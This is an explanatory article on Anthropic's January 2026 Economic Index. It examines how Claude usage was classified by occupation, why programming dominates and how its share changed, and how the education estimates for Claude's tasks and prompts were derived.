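# How Claude usage is concentrated in programming and high-education work: the January 2026 Anthropic Economic Index

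## What did the January 2026 report measure, and how?

People use Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic, for programming more than for any other kind of work. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that about a third of people's conversations with Claude in one week of November 2025, and nearly half of the requests software sent to it directly, matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. The tasks in the conversations also require about one more year of schooling than the average task in the US economy. Anthropic sells Claude and holds the data, and Claude sorted the conversations and requests, so what these figures mean depends on how the company derived them from the raw text.

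The report is the fourth edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series that Anthropic (2025) launched in February 2025 to track AI's effects on labor markets and the economy. The first edition sorted conversations by occupation. The second, which Anthropic (2025) released in March 2025, did the same with data from a newer model. The third edition, from September 2025, compared regions and looked at business use for the first time. Further editions followed in March and June 2026.

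Economists could already study AI at work by estimating which job tasks a language model might do, or by surveying workers about what they used. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the paper behind the first edition of the Index, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) proposed looking at records of use instead. These records show what people typed, so they don't depend on workers' memories or experts' estimates, but they cover only one company's customers. When Anthropic opened the data to questions from the public in July 2026, it noted that the Index reflects patterns in Claude usage and not the labor market as a whole (Anthropic, 2026).

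### The two samples

The January report uses two samples, both from 13 to 20 November 2025. One contains one million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat service. Anthropic drew them at random from the Free, Pro and Max plans, which individuals use, and left out content it had flagged as a possible breach of its safety rules. This sample excludes the Team and Enterprise plans, which organizations buy for their staff. Anthropic treats the sample as mostly consumer use, although much of that use is for work.

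The other million records come from Anthropic's API (application programming interface), which lets programs send text to Claude and get text back without a chat window. For example, a coding tool might submit a file for repair, or a company system might use Claude to sort incoming email. Anthropic treats the API sample as mostly business use. Each API record holds one prompt and one response.

Most of the sampled conversations ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the summary Anthropic (2026) published with the report, and the same model classified them. The sample closed just before Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the figures describe how people used an older generation of Claude. Where the figures involve a judgment of quality, Sonnet 4.5 was mostly assessing its own responses.

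### From a conversation to an occupational group

To count programming, Anthropic took a list of kinds of work from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation through short statements of what its workers do. O*NET has nearly 20,000 of these statements, written in the style of "modifying software to correct errors." US statistics also sort occupations into 22 major groups, such as Management or Construction and Extraction. The Computer and Mathematical group includes programmers, software developers and data specialists, and its share of usage is the Index's closest measure of programming.

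Suppose a nurse keeps a ward's shift hours in a spreadsheet. The script that adds up overtime stops working, so the nurse pastes it and the error message into Claude.ai and asks for a fix. Under the procedure that Handa and colleagues set out, Claude first answers yes or no to whether the conversation possibly involves an occupational task. The word "possibly" makes this criterion broad, and the nurse's request easily meets it.

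Claude then chooses an O*NET task. In the first edition, the full list was too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the researchers arranged the list as a tree. They converted each task statement into a string of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar statements into sets of about 40, and had Claude propose broader headings for them. The tree had 12 headings at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O*NET tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude starts at the top and picks the best fit at every level. The nurse's request would go to information technology, then to something like the programming and debugging of computer systems, and finally to the task of modifying software to correct errors.

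Each task belongs to one or more occupations. When several occupations share a task, the procedure divides its conversations equally among them, so if 900 conversations match a task that three occupations share, each occupation gets 300. The procedure then adds up the occupation counts within each major group. The nurse's conversation counts as one unit under Computer and Mathematical, and not under the group for healthcare practitioners, because the label describes the task, not the job of the person who asked.

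A third of conversations matched computer and mathematical tasks, but that does not mean a third of Claude's users are programmers. Handa and colleagues noted that a question about diet counts toward dietitians even when it comes from someone planning their own meals, and that a request for a basic omelette is not evidence of culinary skill. They also found that 23% of conversations in the first sample were not for work, even after the screening question, and that most of these still matched some occupational task.

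Later data show that the tasks people bring to Claude can differ from their jobs. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude for other things too. People in computer and mathematical jobs were roughly 30% of respondents, which is close to the share of usage made up of computer and mathematical tasks. That doesn't prove they did all of those tasks, and some of the programming surely comes from people in other jobs, like the nurse.

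Using O*NET also distorts the results. It is an American list, but Anthropic applies it to conversations from all over the world. It changes slowly, so it has no entries for work that AI has only just created. Many of its task statements are so general that a single conversation could fit several of them. Handa and colleagues let Claude assign up to three tasks per conversation and got much the same results, which suggests that limiting each conversation to one task has little effect on the results for broad groups.

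### Clio and the minimum cell

Anthropic's researchers study conversations without reading them, using a tool that Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced as Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", and that the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Claude reads each conversation and extracts attributes called facets, such as the topic or the language. The tool groups conversations with similar topics, and Claude writes a title and a summary for each group, under instructions to leave out private details. The tool then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse, showing them only the groups and their sizes.

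The January report uses this tool in two ways. For the occupational figures, Claude picks from categories already defined by O*NET. For what Anthropic calls request clusters, the tool derives the categories from the conversations themselves and gives them labels such as help with debugging and optimizing software. In *Clio*, the technical paper on the tool, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues tested the clustering on synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. The tool recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no clusters containing private information.

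To protect privacy, Anthropic also drops any cell (a task, a country or a combination of the two) with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. For request clusters, the minimums are 500 conversations and 250 accounts. O*NET lists many tasks, and only somewhat more than 3,000 of them appear in the Claude.ai sample of a million conversations. A task may be missing because nobody brought it to Claude, or because only a dozen people did. When Anthropic divides the data more finely, for instance by task within a small country, more of the uncommon uses fall below the minimum.

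### Automation and augmentation

Since the first edition, Anthropic has also classified how people work with Claude into five modes, grouped as automation or augmentation. In automation, Claude carries out the task, and the user either hands it over with little further exchange (the directive mode) or mainly passes back results and error messages until the output works (a feedback loop). In augmentation, the user stays involved in the substance by refining a draft with Claude, asking for an explanation in order to learn, or having Claude check work the user has already done.

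The distinction between automation and augmentation doesn't quite match everyday language. If the nurse tries the repaired script, gets a second error and pastes that in too, the conversation looks like teamwork but counts as a feedback loop, which is a form of automation. If the nurse had asked why the script failed, in order to write the next one alone, the conversation would count as learning. Handa and colleagues had people check 150 of these labels, and the reviewers agreed with 90.7% of them. The researchers also noted that users may rework an answer after copying it out of the chat window, which would make some apparent automation closer to augmentation.

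On Claude.ai, augmentation led automation by 56% to 41% in January 2025. Automation was slightly ahead in August, at 49% to 47%, and by November augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. The rest fit neither category. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, had led users to collaborate more. A change of classifier may also explain the latest shift, since Anthropic switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between the August and November samples. It had earlier found that such switches had modest effects, but the shares moved by only four or five percentage points.

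About three-quarters of the records in the API sample count as automation. Much of that must be real, since companies build software around Claude so that nobody has to type the prompts. Some may come from how the data is recorded, because a single prompt and response can show little back-and-forth.

### The five primitives

The January edition added a set of measures that Anthropic calls economic primitives, meaning simple facts about each exchange that economists can combine. The same task label can cover very different work. "Debugging" includes both fixing a nurse's broken formula and overhauling an entire code base, which have very different consequences for how much labor an employer needs. Anthropic therefore asked Claude nine further questions about every transcript, grouped under five headings.

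The table shows what the questions cover and gives the results for two of the request clusters on Claude.ai, one about developing and debugging software and the other about managing everyday personal life.

| Primitive | What Claude estimates | Software development | Personal life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a person would need alone; time with Claude; whether the conversation holds several tasks | 3.3 hours alone | 1.8 hours alone |
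| Skills | Whether the user could have done it without Claude; years of schooling needed to understand the prompt and the response | 82% could have | 96% could have |
| Use case | Work, coursework or personal | 64% work | 17% work |
| Autonomy | How much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 61% | 78% |

Autonomy is similar to automation, but a conversation can be high in one and low in the other. Someone who asks for a paragraph in French and takes the result has automated the task completely, though Claude had few decisions to make. A user could also go through many rounds on the design of a website and still leave most of the choices to Claude.

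Use case matters most for interpreting the programming figures. In the Claude.ai sample, 46% of conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use. Even among software requests, more than a third were not for work, so the "computer and mathematical" share includes students' exercises and hobby projects. In the API sample, 74% of use was for work.

These numbers are Claude's estimates, unlike Anthropic's count of a million conversations. Claude estimated that the software requests among those conversations would take a professional 3.3 hours each, and judged that 61% of them had succeeded. Nobody timed the work or asked the users whether their code worked.

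### How Anthropic checked the classifiers

In an older published check of the O*NET labels, Handa and colleagues reviewed 150 conversations by hand and judged the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level of the tree, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of the O*NET task. About one conversation in seven therefore had a task label they did not accept. Many of these errors don't affect the main finding, because a conversation assigned to the wrong programming task still counts as programming. The share of a whole occupational group should be more reliable than the ranking of single tasks within it.

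Anthropic checked the new primitives more lightly. For Claude.ai, it compared Claude's answers with those of a human researcher on a small set of transcripts. The transcripts came from users who had submitted feedback, which gave Anthropic permission to read them, but these users' conversations may not be typical. For the API, it had no such permission, so it used a mix of internal and synthetic data. It reworked or discarded questions that performed poorly. For some primitives, including success, answers to a simple question matched the human ratings better than answers to an elaborate one. Claude did much better on the two time estimates and autonomy when it reasoned step by step before answering, so Anthropic kept that step only for those three measures.

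Anthropic claims only what it calls directional accuracy for these measures. If Claude rates one kind of task as longer or harder than another, the order is probably right, but the size of the difference may not be. Anthropic wrote that none of the measures "should be taken as exact or definitive". The report doesn't give the size of the hand-checked set or the rate of agreement, though Handa and colleagues published both for the earlier labels. Two outside comparisons lend the measures some support. Prompts take more schooling to understand in occupations where more workers hold degrees, and Claude's time estimates correlate with actual times on software tasks.

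In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a pilot with outside researchers, which gave a better view of what can go wrong. The researchers came from Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The researchers received categories and percentages but never the conversations. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, the risk of helping people misuse Claude, and accuracy, but had no control over the conclusions.

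The pilot showed that a badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them. The mistake is hard to notice because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff rewrite their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside teams could not, because each round would have needed a new privacy review. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, where they could compare answers with the text. WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, and some questions that had worked well on it gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. One of Oxford's questions worked so badly that Anthropic removed all its results, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

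The same appendix describes a problem that can affect even clearly worded questions. If Claude must answer a question for every conversation, it will do so even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In Anthropic's invented example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and may conclude that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to be sedentary. This problem could also affect the January measures. A three-word prompt gives Claude very little from which to estimate the schooling needed to understand it, and many conversations stop before anyone could tell whether the task succeeded.

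In Clio's original tests, which concerned topics, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. Anthropic warned the outside teams against citing the published accuracy figures in support of clusters about Claude's behavior or users' feelings. The success rate is a judgment of how well Claude performed, so it also needs its own evidence. The occupational shares are better supported because they rest on a choice from a fixed list, the kind of question Anthropic recommends for measuring how common something is.

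### What one conversation or one record stands for

Half of the report's data were conversations, and the other half were single exchanges between a program and Claude through the API. This difference affects every percentage from the API. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), published the same day as the report, described all of the data as a sample from "2 million real Claude conversations".

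API requests reach Anthropic with nothing linking them to earlier requests. If a programmer's coding tool calls Claude 80 times in an afternoon to send files and test results, the API data treats those calls as 80 separate exchanges, any of which may enter the sample, whereas an equally long discussion on Claude.ai would be one conversation. If coding tools make more calls per job than other software does, the programming share of the API sample overstates programming's share of the jobs. But a firm that sends Claude 10,000 invoices one at a time also inflates the share of office work, and the published data don't show which effect is larger. The figure of nearly half of API records is therefore a share of requests, and it can't be converted into a share of companies or projects.

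A small number of heavy users could skew the Claude.ai results. Programmers, for example, might open a new chat for every bug. Handa and colleagues tested for this in the first edition by counting the accounts behind each task instead of the conversations. The occupational shares hardly changed, but the test did not cover the API.

Conversations also differ in size. In the June edition, Anthropic measured work-related conversations in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and produces. Conversations that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. The January shares count each conversation once. Weighting by tokens instead would give app-building conversations at least fifteen times the weight of explanations, and the programming share might well exceed a third. Weighting by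 hours saved or money earned would give different results again, but the January shares don't measure either.

Claude usage varies over the year, so a single week may not be typical. Anthropic began sampling every day in 2026 and found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The November 2025 sample comes from an ordinary stretch of the working and academic year, but the first edition's occupational data came from 16 to 23 December 2024, when many offices and universities were winding down for the holidays. Part of any change between the two, especially in coursework, may therefore be seasonal.

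## How much of Claude usage is programming, and is the share falling?

In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of the Claude.ai sample and 46% of the API sample. No other occupational group had even half that share in either sample. The share on Claude.ai had fallen from a peak of 40% in March 2025, but the share in the API was still rising. This is partly because programmers were moving from the chat window to tools that use Claude through the API, so the fall on Claude.ai doesn't mean people were programming less with Claude.

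### The distribution in November 2025

Anthropic gives the shares of the largest groups in two chapters of the January report, and the figures differ. The table shows both, with a dash where a chapter's text has no number.

| Occupational group | Claude.ai, chapter 1 | Claude.ai, chapter 2 | API, chapter 1 | API, chapter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 34% | 36% | 46% | 52% |
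| Educational Instruction and Library | 15% | 16% | – | 4% |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports and Media | – | 11% | – | 6% |
| Office and Administrative Support | – | 8% | 13% | 15% |

Education is the second-largest group on Claude.ai, and it grew from 9% of conversations in January 2025 to 15% in November. It is mostly help with coursework and review, along with writing teaching materials. Coursework made up 19% of the sample, more than the whole education group, so some of it must match tasks in other groups, probably including programming.

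The arts and media group consists largely of writing tasks. After shrinking steadily in the earlier reports, it grew on Claude.ai between August and November because more people used Claude to copyedit and to write and refine fiction. Life, physical and social science tasks lost share in both samples over the same period.

In the API, the second-largest group is office and administrative work, which rose by three percentage points from August to reach 13% in November. Anthropic takes this as a sign that businesses are handing routine back-office work to Claude. It gives five clusters of requests as examples: writing personalized sales emails to other companies (0.47% of API records), analyzing business email and drafting replies (0.28%), building and maintaining invoice-processing systems (0.24%), sorting emails under fixed labels (0.23%), and managing calendars and appointments (0.16%).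 Together these make up only about 1.4% of the records, so most of the office work in the API must be something else. The invoice cluster may also be partly programming, since it includes building the systems.

According to the chapter 2 figures, the four groups in the table account for 71% of Claude.ai usage and 77% of API usage. The other 18 major groups make up the rest. On Claude.ai, these include healthcare and community and social service, where people look for advice on personal matters. Such requests are much less common in API traffic.

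Programming use also differs somewhat between the two samples. Among the more demanding tasks, API customers use Claude heavily for security analysis, software testing and code review. People on Claude.ai are more likely to work through a problem over several messages or to ask for instruction.

### Why the same group has two figures

The programming share is 34% in one chapter and 36% in the next, and the API figure is 46% in the first and 52% in the second. Anthropic doesn't explain these differences. The most likely reason is that the two chapters divide by different totals. The chart in chapter 1 shows shares of all sampled conversations, while Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies the published data, defines a group's share as a percentage of *classified* O*NET tasks. Some conversations have no usable task label, either because Claude could not assign one or because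 the task fell below the privacy minimum. If Anthropic leaves those conversations out of the total, every group's share goes up.

If the programming conversations that make up 34% of all Claude.ai conversations also make up 36% of the classified ones, then about 94% of the sample was classified (34/36). The education figures also give about 94% (15/16). In the API sample, programming gives 88% (46/52) and office work gives 87% (13/15). The close match within each sample is what one would expect if Anthropic had simply dropped the unlabeled records, though rounded percentages can't prove it. About 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 12% of API records would then lack a usable label.

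Coding made up 36% of Anthropic's total Claude.ai sample in August 2025, according to its September report, and 34% three months later, according to chapter 1 of the January report. Chapter 2 of the January report gives a figure of 36%, but comparing that with the August figure would wrongly suggest that the share had not changed.

### Programming and the workforce

Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report. Their tasks account for 34% of Claude.ai conversations, roughly 8.5 times their share of employment. Because the 4% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from a little over seven to nearly ten. The same calculation gives about 11.5 for the API. Management is under-represented, with 7% of US employment but 4% of the Claude sessions in the June report.

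The calculation compares worldwide conversations with the US workforce, and it includes hobby projects and student exercises. Counting only work conversations should make the over-representation larger, because 64% of requests in the main software development cluster were for work, compared with 46% of all conversations. If the 64% figure also applied to the rest of the Computer and Mathematical group, work-related programming would make up about 22% of all Claude.ai conversations. It would then make up nearly half of work conversations, which is about twelve times the group's share of US employment. This estimate is rough because the rest of the group includes data analysis and mathematics, which may have a different mix of purposes.

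The average of the two samples, 40%, is not a reliable estimate of programming's share of all Claude usage, because Anthropic chose to include a million items in each and doesn't say how much total traffic each represents. The API sample also covers only requests sent directly to the company, according to a footnote in Anthropic's March 2026 report, so it leaves out businesses that use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Programming could be more or less common among those businesses.

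### Ten tasks out of three thousand

The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of Claude.ai conversations in the November 2025 sample. If conversations had been spread evenly over the roughly 3,000 O*NET tasks in the sample, any ten would have accounted for a third of one percent. Anthropic notes that most of the heavily used tasks relate to coding.

The most common task was modifying software to correct errors, with 6% of conversations, or about 60,000 out of the million. The other nine tasks in the top ten averaged 2% each. The remaining tasks averaged roughly 250 conversations each, and many had far fewer. The API sample was more concentrated. Modifying software to correct errors made up one record in ten, and its top ten tasks made up 32%, up four percentage points since August.

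Usage can become more concentrated in the ten most common tasks even as programming's share falls. On Claude.ai, the top-ten share rose from 21% in January 2025 to 23% in August and 24% in November, while programming fell from its March peak of 40% to 34%. People may have brought fewer of the less common programming tasks while use for the most common ones stayed steady, or a growing use such as tutoring may have moved into the top ten.

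Anthropic suggested in January that the rising concentration showed that the highest-value applications were still producing outsized economic value. The data only weakly support this, because the top-ten share counts conversations and records regardless of their value. The top-ten share on Claude.ai also fell sharply in the next edition.

### From January 2025 to February 2026

The next table collects figures from successive editions. Anthropic began publishing API data with the August 2025 sample, so the earlier rows cover only Claude.ai. The February 2026 figures come from the March report, except for the API's programming share, which is calculated here from the growth Anthropic reported.

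| Sample | Programming, Claude.ai | Programming, API | Top ten tasks, Claude.ai | Top ten tasks, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | below 40% | – | 21% | – |
| March 2025 | 40% | – | – | – |
| August 2025 | 36% | 44% | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 35%, with newer occupation codes | about 50% | 19% | 33% |

Random sampling error explains little of these changes, because in a random sample of a million conversations, a share of 34% would typically be off by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Differences in how and when Anthropic took the measurements are a bigger concern. The switch of classifier could account for some of the two-point drop between August and November, but it seems less likely to explain all of the drop of six percentage points between March and November.

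The February figure of 35%, which looks like a slight recovery, conflicts with another figure in the same report. Anthropic wrote that the Computer and Mathematical share had decreased by 18% on Claude.ai since August 2025, while increasing by 14% in the API. An 18% drop from August's 36% would leave about 30%. If the 18% means percentage points, the share would be only 18%, which is even further from 35%.

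A footnote in the online version gives a probable explanation. Anthropic notes that the 35% figure uses the 2019 edition of the O*NET occupation codes, while the previous reports used the 2010 edition. An occupation and its tasks can move from one major group to another between editions, so a conversation about the same task may count as programming under one edition but not the other.

The text of the March report doesn't specify which codes Anthropic used to calculate the 18% decline. If it used the old codes throughout, the February share was about 30%, and the new codes add roughly five percentage points. If it used the new ones, the August share must have been about 43%, rather than the 36% published at the time. Either way, the programming share on Claude.ai fell by between six and eight percentage points in six months, and the apparent rise from 34% to 35% comes from the change of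 codes. The decline would also have been faster between November and February than in the three months before.

### Programming moves to Claude Code

One of the two main reasons Anthropic gives for the changes on Claude.ai is that programmers have been moving to Claude Code, which works directly on their files and sends its requests through the API. By February 2026, Claude Code made up a large share of traffic in the API sample.

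If a few programmers switch from Claude.ai to Claude Code, programming's share of Claude.ai conversations can fall noticeably, even if nobody stops programming with Claude. Suppose 40 of every 100 conversations on Claude.ai are about programming, and nine of those move to Claude Code. The remaining 31 are 34% of the 91 conversations left on Claude.ai. This drop from 40% to 34% is as large as the one Anthropic recorded between March and November 2025.

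The nine conversations would become many more than nine records, because the API sample counts each request from a coding tool separately. If a programmer asks for a new login page, Claude Code may send one request to work out how the existing code is organized, several to write the new parts, and others to test them and fix what fails. The API's programming share therefore grows faster than the amount of work that has moved.

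Splitting up the work also explains why the API's top-ten share rose only from 32% to 33% while its programming share kept growing. Requests from a single job can match many different O*NET tasks, so the additional programming is spread over many of them. The top-ten share therefore understates how much of API usage is programming.

The growth of Claude Code makes the API sample harder to interpret as business use, because a Claude Code request may come from a company's engineering team or from someone building a game at home. In the June report, Anthropic found that personal use of Claude Code rises at weekends, as it does in chat, though from a lower level. Sessions on backend architecture, data storage and debugging APIs become less common, while those on games, quantitative trading and designing AI agents become more common.

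The evidence that users moved their programming from Claude.ai to Claude Code is indirect. The programming share fell on Claude.ai and rose in the API while Claude Code's traffic grew, but the March report doesn't measure how many users switched. Some of the new programming in the API may come from people who never used Claude.ai or who use both. Switching is still the most natural explanation, since the two products serve the same people and Claude Code saves them from copying code back and forth.

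Anthropic singled out two kinds of automated work whose shares of API use at least doubled between November and February. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential business customers and drafting emails to them. The other was trading, where software uses Claude to monitor markets and propose investments. The programming share of API use also rose.

### New users and casual requests

The other reason is that more people began using Claude for everyday matters. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Work therefore made up about 46% in both months. The additional personal requests were about things like sports results, product comparisons and home maintenance.

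New users can lower the programming share even if programmers use Claude as much as before. In the earlier example, where 40 of 100 conversations were about programming, adding 18 about recipes or football scores lowers the share to 34%.

The February sample ran from the 5th to the 12th, and Anthropic notes that this overlapped with its Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. The request clusters with the newest users on average included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party. Those with the most established users included AI research, fundraising for startups, and work with git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code.

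New users probably don't account for all of the rise in personal use, though. In February, 44% of the newest users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Even that 38% was higher than the 35% Anthropic had measured across all users in November.

Part of the rise in personal use comes from the drop in coursework, which automatically raises the shares of everything else. With coursework excluded, personal use rose from 43% of conversations in November to 48% in February, an increase of about five percentage points instead of seven.

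The drop in coursework was partly seasonal. Coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break during the February sample, but it also fell by five points in countries where classes were in session. The smaller drop could be partly explained by many new users who weren't students, or by a lighter workload early in the term.

Since the work share held steady while programming declined, other kinds of work probably grew. Management tasks, which included analytical work such as preparing an investment memo as well as answering customers' questions, rose from 3% of Claude.ai traffic in August to 5% in February. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. People were mostly spreading their conversations more evenly over known uses of Claude, rather than finding new ones.

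The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations as new users joined, and a comparison with established users, who had signed up at least six months earlier, suggests how. These tasks made up 20.7% of conversations among established users and 22.2% among newer ones, so each group was more concentrated than the whole sample. This can happen if the groups favor different tasks, because a task that is very common among newcomers but rare among established users takes up a smaller share once Anthropic pools their conversations. Newcomers made overall usage more varied because they wanted different things, even though their own requests were slightly less varied than those of established users.

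Neither explanation shows whether programming's share of *all* Claude usage has fallen. That share was shrinking on Claude.ai and growing in the API, so the overall direction depends on how fast each kind of traffic grew. Combining the two would also require deciding how many API requests count as one conversation.

### What Claude produced in spring 2026

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled usage every day and grouped ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a newer product in which Claude carries out longer tasks. It also reported some results for Claude Code separately. These changes make the June figures hard to compare with those from earlier reports.

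The text of the June report gives no exact figure for programming's share of usage. It only compares that share with the roughly 30% of survey respondents who have computer and mathematical jobs. A share near 30% would fit the lower of the two possible figures for February, but the comparison is too loose to show whether the trend continued.

The weekday and weekend figures for personal use in spring 2026 average about 39% if every day counts equally, a little below February's 42%. The true average may be lower still, because there is probably more traffic on weekdays, when personal use is lower. The drop may have happened because some of the people who arrived with the Super Bowl advertisements stopped using Claude, or because the inclusion of Cowork raised the share of work.

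The main addition in June was a classification of conversations by their main output, which Anthropic calls an artifact. Claude sorted the conversations into more than 30 categories. About 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produced an artifact. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Conversational outputs, such as explanations and guidance, made up about a third of conversations, written products such as documents and presentations made up another third, and code and other technical work made up only about a sixth.

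A sixth is much less than the programming share in any earlier sample, but the two measures count different things. If the nurse whose overtime script stopped working asks only why it failed, the output is an explanation rather than code, though the conversation may still match a computer and mathematical task. The output measure therefore leaves out much of the discussion, planning and teaching that goes into programming. It can also include code for another occupation's work, such as a script a biologist uses to analyze measurements. These figures cover only chat and Cowork, so they also miss the programming that people now do in Claude Code.

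Claude's output varies with the purpose of the conversation. When people use Claude for work, they most often get a document or report (20% of work conversations), followed by an explanation (9%), an email draft (7%), or an analysis or summary (6%). Coursework conversations produce documents and reports about as often, but they produce explanations more than twice as often (20%). Another 11% produce educational materials, and 6% produce academic papers. Of personal conversations, 25% produce an explanation, 22% a recommendation, and only 6% a document.

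People use Claude to produce some outputs mainly for work and others mainly for personal reasons. Of the conversations that produced database queries, 82% were for work, and the figures for blog articles and marketing content were nearly as high. More than 80% of the conversations that produced recipes, creative writing or guidance were personal. Other outputs, such as plans, were split more evenly. Of the conversations that produced plans, 44% were for work, often for a new business or a content strategy, and 49% were for personal uses such as travel itineraries and workout schedules.

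Some people also use Claude Code for work other than programming, such as writing blog posts and articles. A typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post or article contains a single prompt from the user, while a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces one takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth.

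## How much education does the work brought to Claude require?

The tasks people bring to Claude.ai require, on average, about as much schooling as an associate's degree, a two-year college degree in the US. In the January report, Anthropic estimated 14.4 years of education for those tasks, compared with 13.2 years for all tasks in the US economy. It also estimated that a reader would need 12.2 years of schooling to understand what users wrote. That last figure describes the users' text rather than the kind of work, so it doesn't mean that users know less than their tasks demand.

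### Predicted task education

O*NET doesn't give the schooling that each task takes, and official statistics give education levels only for whole occupations. To get from occupations to tasks, Anthropic first turned each task statement into an embedding, the same kind of string of numbers that Handa and colleagues used to group similar tasks. Anthropic then used those numbers to predict years of schooling with a formula of this kind:

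predicted years = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x's are the numbers in the embedding, and the b's are weights. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that bring its predictions as close as possible to known values. Here, those values are the education levels of the occupations the tasks come from. Anthropic used ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights. The penalty makes the model less likely to fit chance wording in individual statements, but it also pulls the predictions somewhat toward the average.

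The years of education predicted for a task can differ greatly from the figure for its occupation. Legal secretaries, for example, typically have a high school education, or 12 years of schooling. One of their tasks is to search legal publications and databases for laws and court decisions that bear on a pending case. The model predicts 17.7 years for that task because its description resembles those of tasks listed for lawyers and paralegals, and the model fits a single set of weights to all of them.

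The averages of 13.2 and 14.4 years weight tasks by employment, not by the number of conversations. Fixing software errors came up in about 60,000 of the million conversations, but a task with the same employment that came up only 15 times counts just as much. So the heavy use of Claude for programming doesn't raise the 14.4 figure, and the average per conversation could be higher or lower than 14.4 years.

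With this way of counting, the result depends on sample size. A task enters the Claude.ai average once it clears the privacy minimum. With ten million conversations instead of one million, many rarer tasks would clear it, and if every task did, the two averages would be identical. The national average also includes the tasks seen on Claude.ai, so the gap between those tasks and all the others must be wider than 1.2 years. If the tasks seen on Claude.ai made up a quarter of the employment weight, the rest would average 12.8 years, which is 1.6 years less than the Claude.ai tasks.

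"High-education work" therefore means work that takes about one year more schooling than the US average. The average for Claude's tasks is 14.4 years, well below the 16 years a bachelor's degree takes. Some tasks, such as the legal search, look like graduate-level work, but most usage must involve tasks that need less schooling for the average to be that low.

Years of schooling also differ from skill. Anthropic gives the example of an electrician connecting wires to circuit breakers and transformers. The model predicts that this task requires little education, but David Autor and Neil Thompson, economists who study how automation changes the expertise a job needs, would count it as expert work. Electricians learn it through on-the-job training, which years of schooling don't measure. The distinction matters when Anthropic uses these predictions to estimate what would remain of a job without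 the tasks Claude already does.

### Prompt education

Prompt education, by contrast, is Claude's estimate of the schooling needed to understand the user's side of a conversation. Anthropic blurs this distinction in its documentation for the published data, where it describes the variable as the education "required for the task".

The nurse with the broken overtime script shows why this is misleading. Fixing software is a programmer's task, and its predicted education doesn't depend on how the nurse words the request. The prompt might contain one plain sentence, an error message and 30 lines of code. Claude has to give all of this a single number, which would be different if the nurse had described the problem without pasting in the code.

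Prompts in the November 2025 Claude.ai sample required an average of 12.2 years of education, about the level of a high school graduate. Anthropic reported an average of 13.8 years for the main software development cluster, which held 147,984 conversations (about 15% of the sample), and 9.1 years for the 26,460 conversations about managing personal life. Without the software cluster, the overall average would be about 11.9 years, so it raised the figure by only 0.3 years.

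By February 2026 the average had fallen to 11.9 years. Programmers' move from Claude.ai to Claude Code explains little of this. If programming fell from 34% to about 30% of conversations, and programming prompts averaged about two years more than the rest, the overall average would drop by less than a tenth of a year. The growth of seven percentage points in personal use probably mattered more. It would lower the average by about 0.2 years if the added requests were as simple as those about personal life and replaced requests of average complexity.

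New users also write simpler prompts. In February, established users' prompts averaged a level of 12.3 years of education, compared with 11.5 for newer users, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The average for established users was about the same as the average for all users in November. This is consistent with the fall coming mostly from a change in who was using Claude, though the November sample also included new users.

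### What the tasks pay

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic also assigned each task the average hourly wage of the US workers whose occupation performs it. For example, only food science technicians compute the moisture or salt content of food products, so that task gets their average wage of $26.15. When several occupations share a task, Anthropic averages their wages, giving more weight to occupations that employ more people and spend more of their time on it.

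The wage measure, unlike predicted task education, accounts for how often people use Claude for each task. The table gives the averages listed in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an outside summary of the March report.

| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $49.30 | – |
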